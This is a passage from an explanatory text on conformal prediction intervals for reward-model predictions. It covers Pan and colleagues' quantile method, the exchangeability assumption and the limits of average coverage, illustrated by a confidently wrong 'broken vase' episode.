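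Pan and colleagues' version can give asymmetric intervals. Their reward model predicts quantiles that divide the range of possible rewards into K pieces of equal probability. For each calibration example, they find the smallest number of neighbouring pieces for which the shortest run of that many pieces contains the true reward. They then use the same position formula to choose the number of pieces for new intervals. They held out 20% of the training data for calibration.

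#### Exchangeable data

The coverage guarantee, which Pan and colleagues prove, assumes that the n calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. The new example's result is then equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 results, so it falls at or below the chosen position at least 90% of the time.

Episodes drawn at random from one fixed pool satisfy the assumption, but episodes from an agent that is still learning violate it because the later ones come from a different policy. Choosing which episodes the expert scores by how uncertain their predicted rewards are also violates it, so the calibration set has to be a random sample of the episodes whose rewards the model will predict. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training may make their intervals unreliable.

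#### Average coverage and ranking

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is only an average over episodes. Suppose 90% of episodes are familiar and 10% include a broken vase. If the intervals contain the true reward in every familiar episode and miss it in every vase episode, coverage is exactly 90%, even though the predictor is confidently wrong about every broken vase.

Widening the intervals in the nine-episode example wouldn't help much with the vase episode. Its predicted score was 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the corrected interval runs from about 0.64 to 1.35, still far from the true score of −1. The correction also multiplies every error bar by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged, so the expert would get the same episodes to review.

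Pan and colleagues also prove the stronger result that coverage becomes approximately correct for individual inputs as the calibration set grows. The proof assumes that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones for nearly all inputs, which largely means assuming that the model hasn't confused different kinds of response. The inputs exempt from this assumption could include the rare, unfamiliar ones. Their quantile loss only fits the spread of scores at labeled examples, so it doesn't widen the interval for a response unlike any of those examples.
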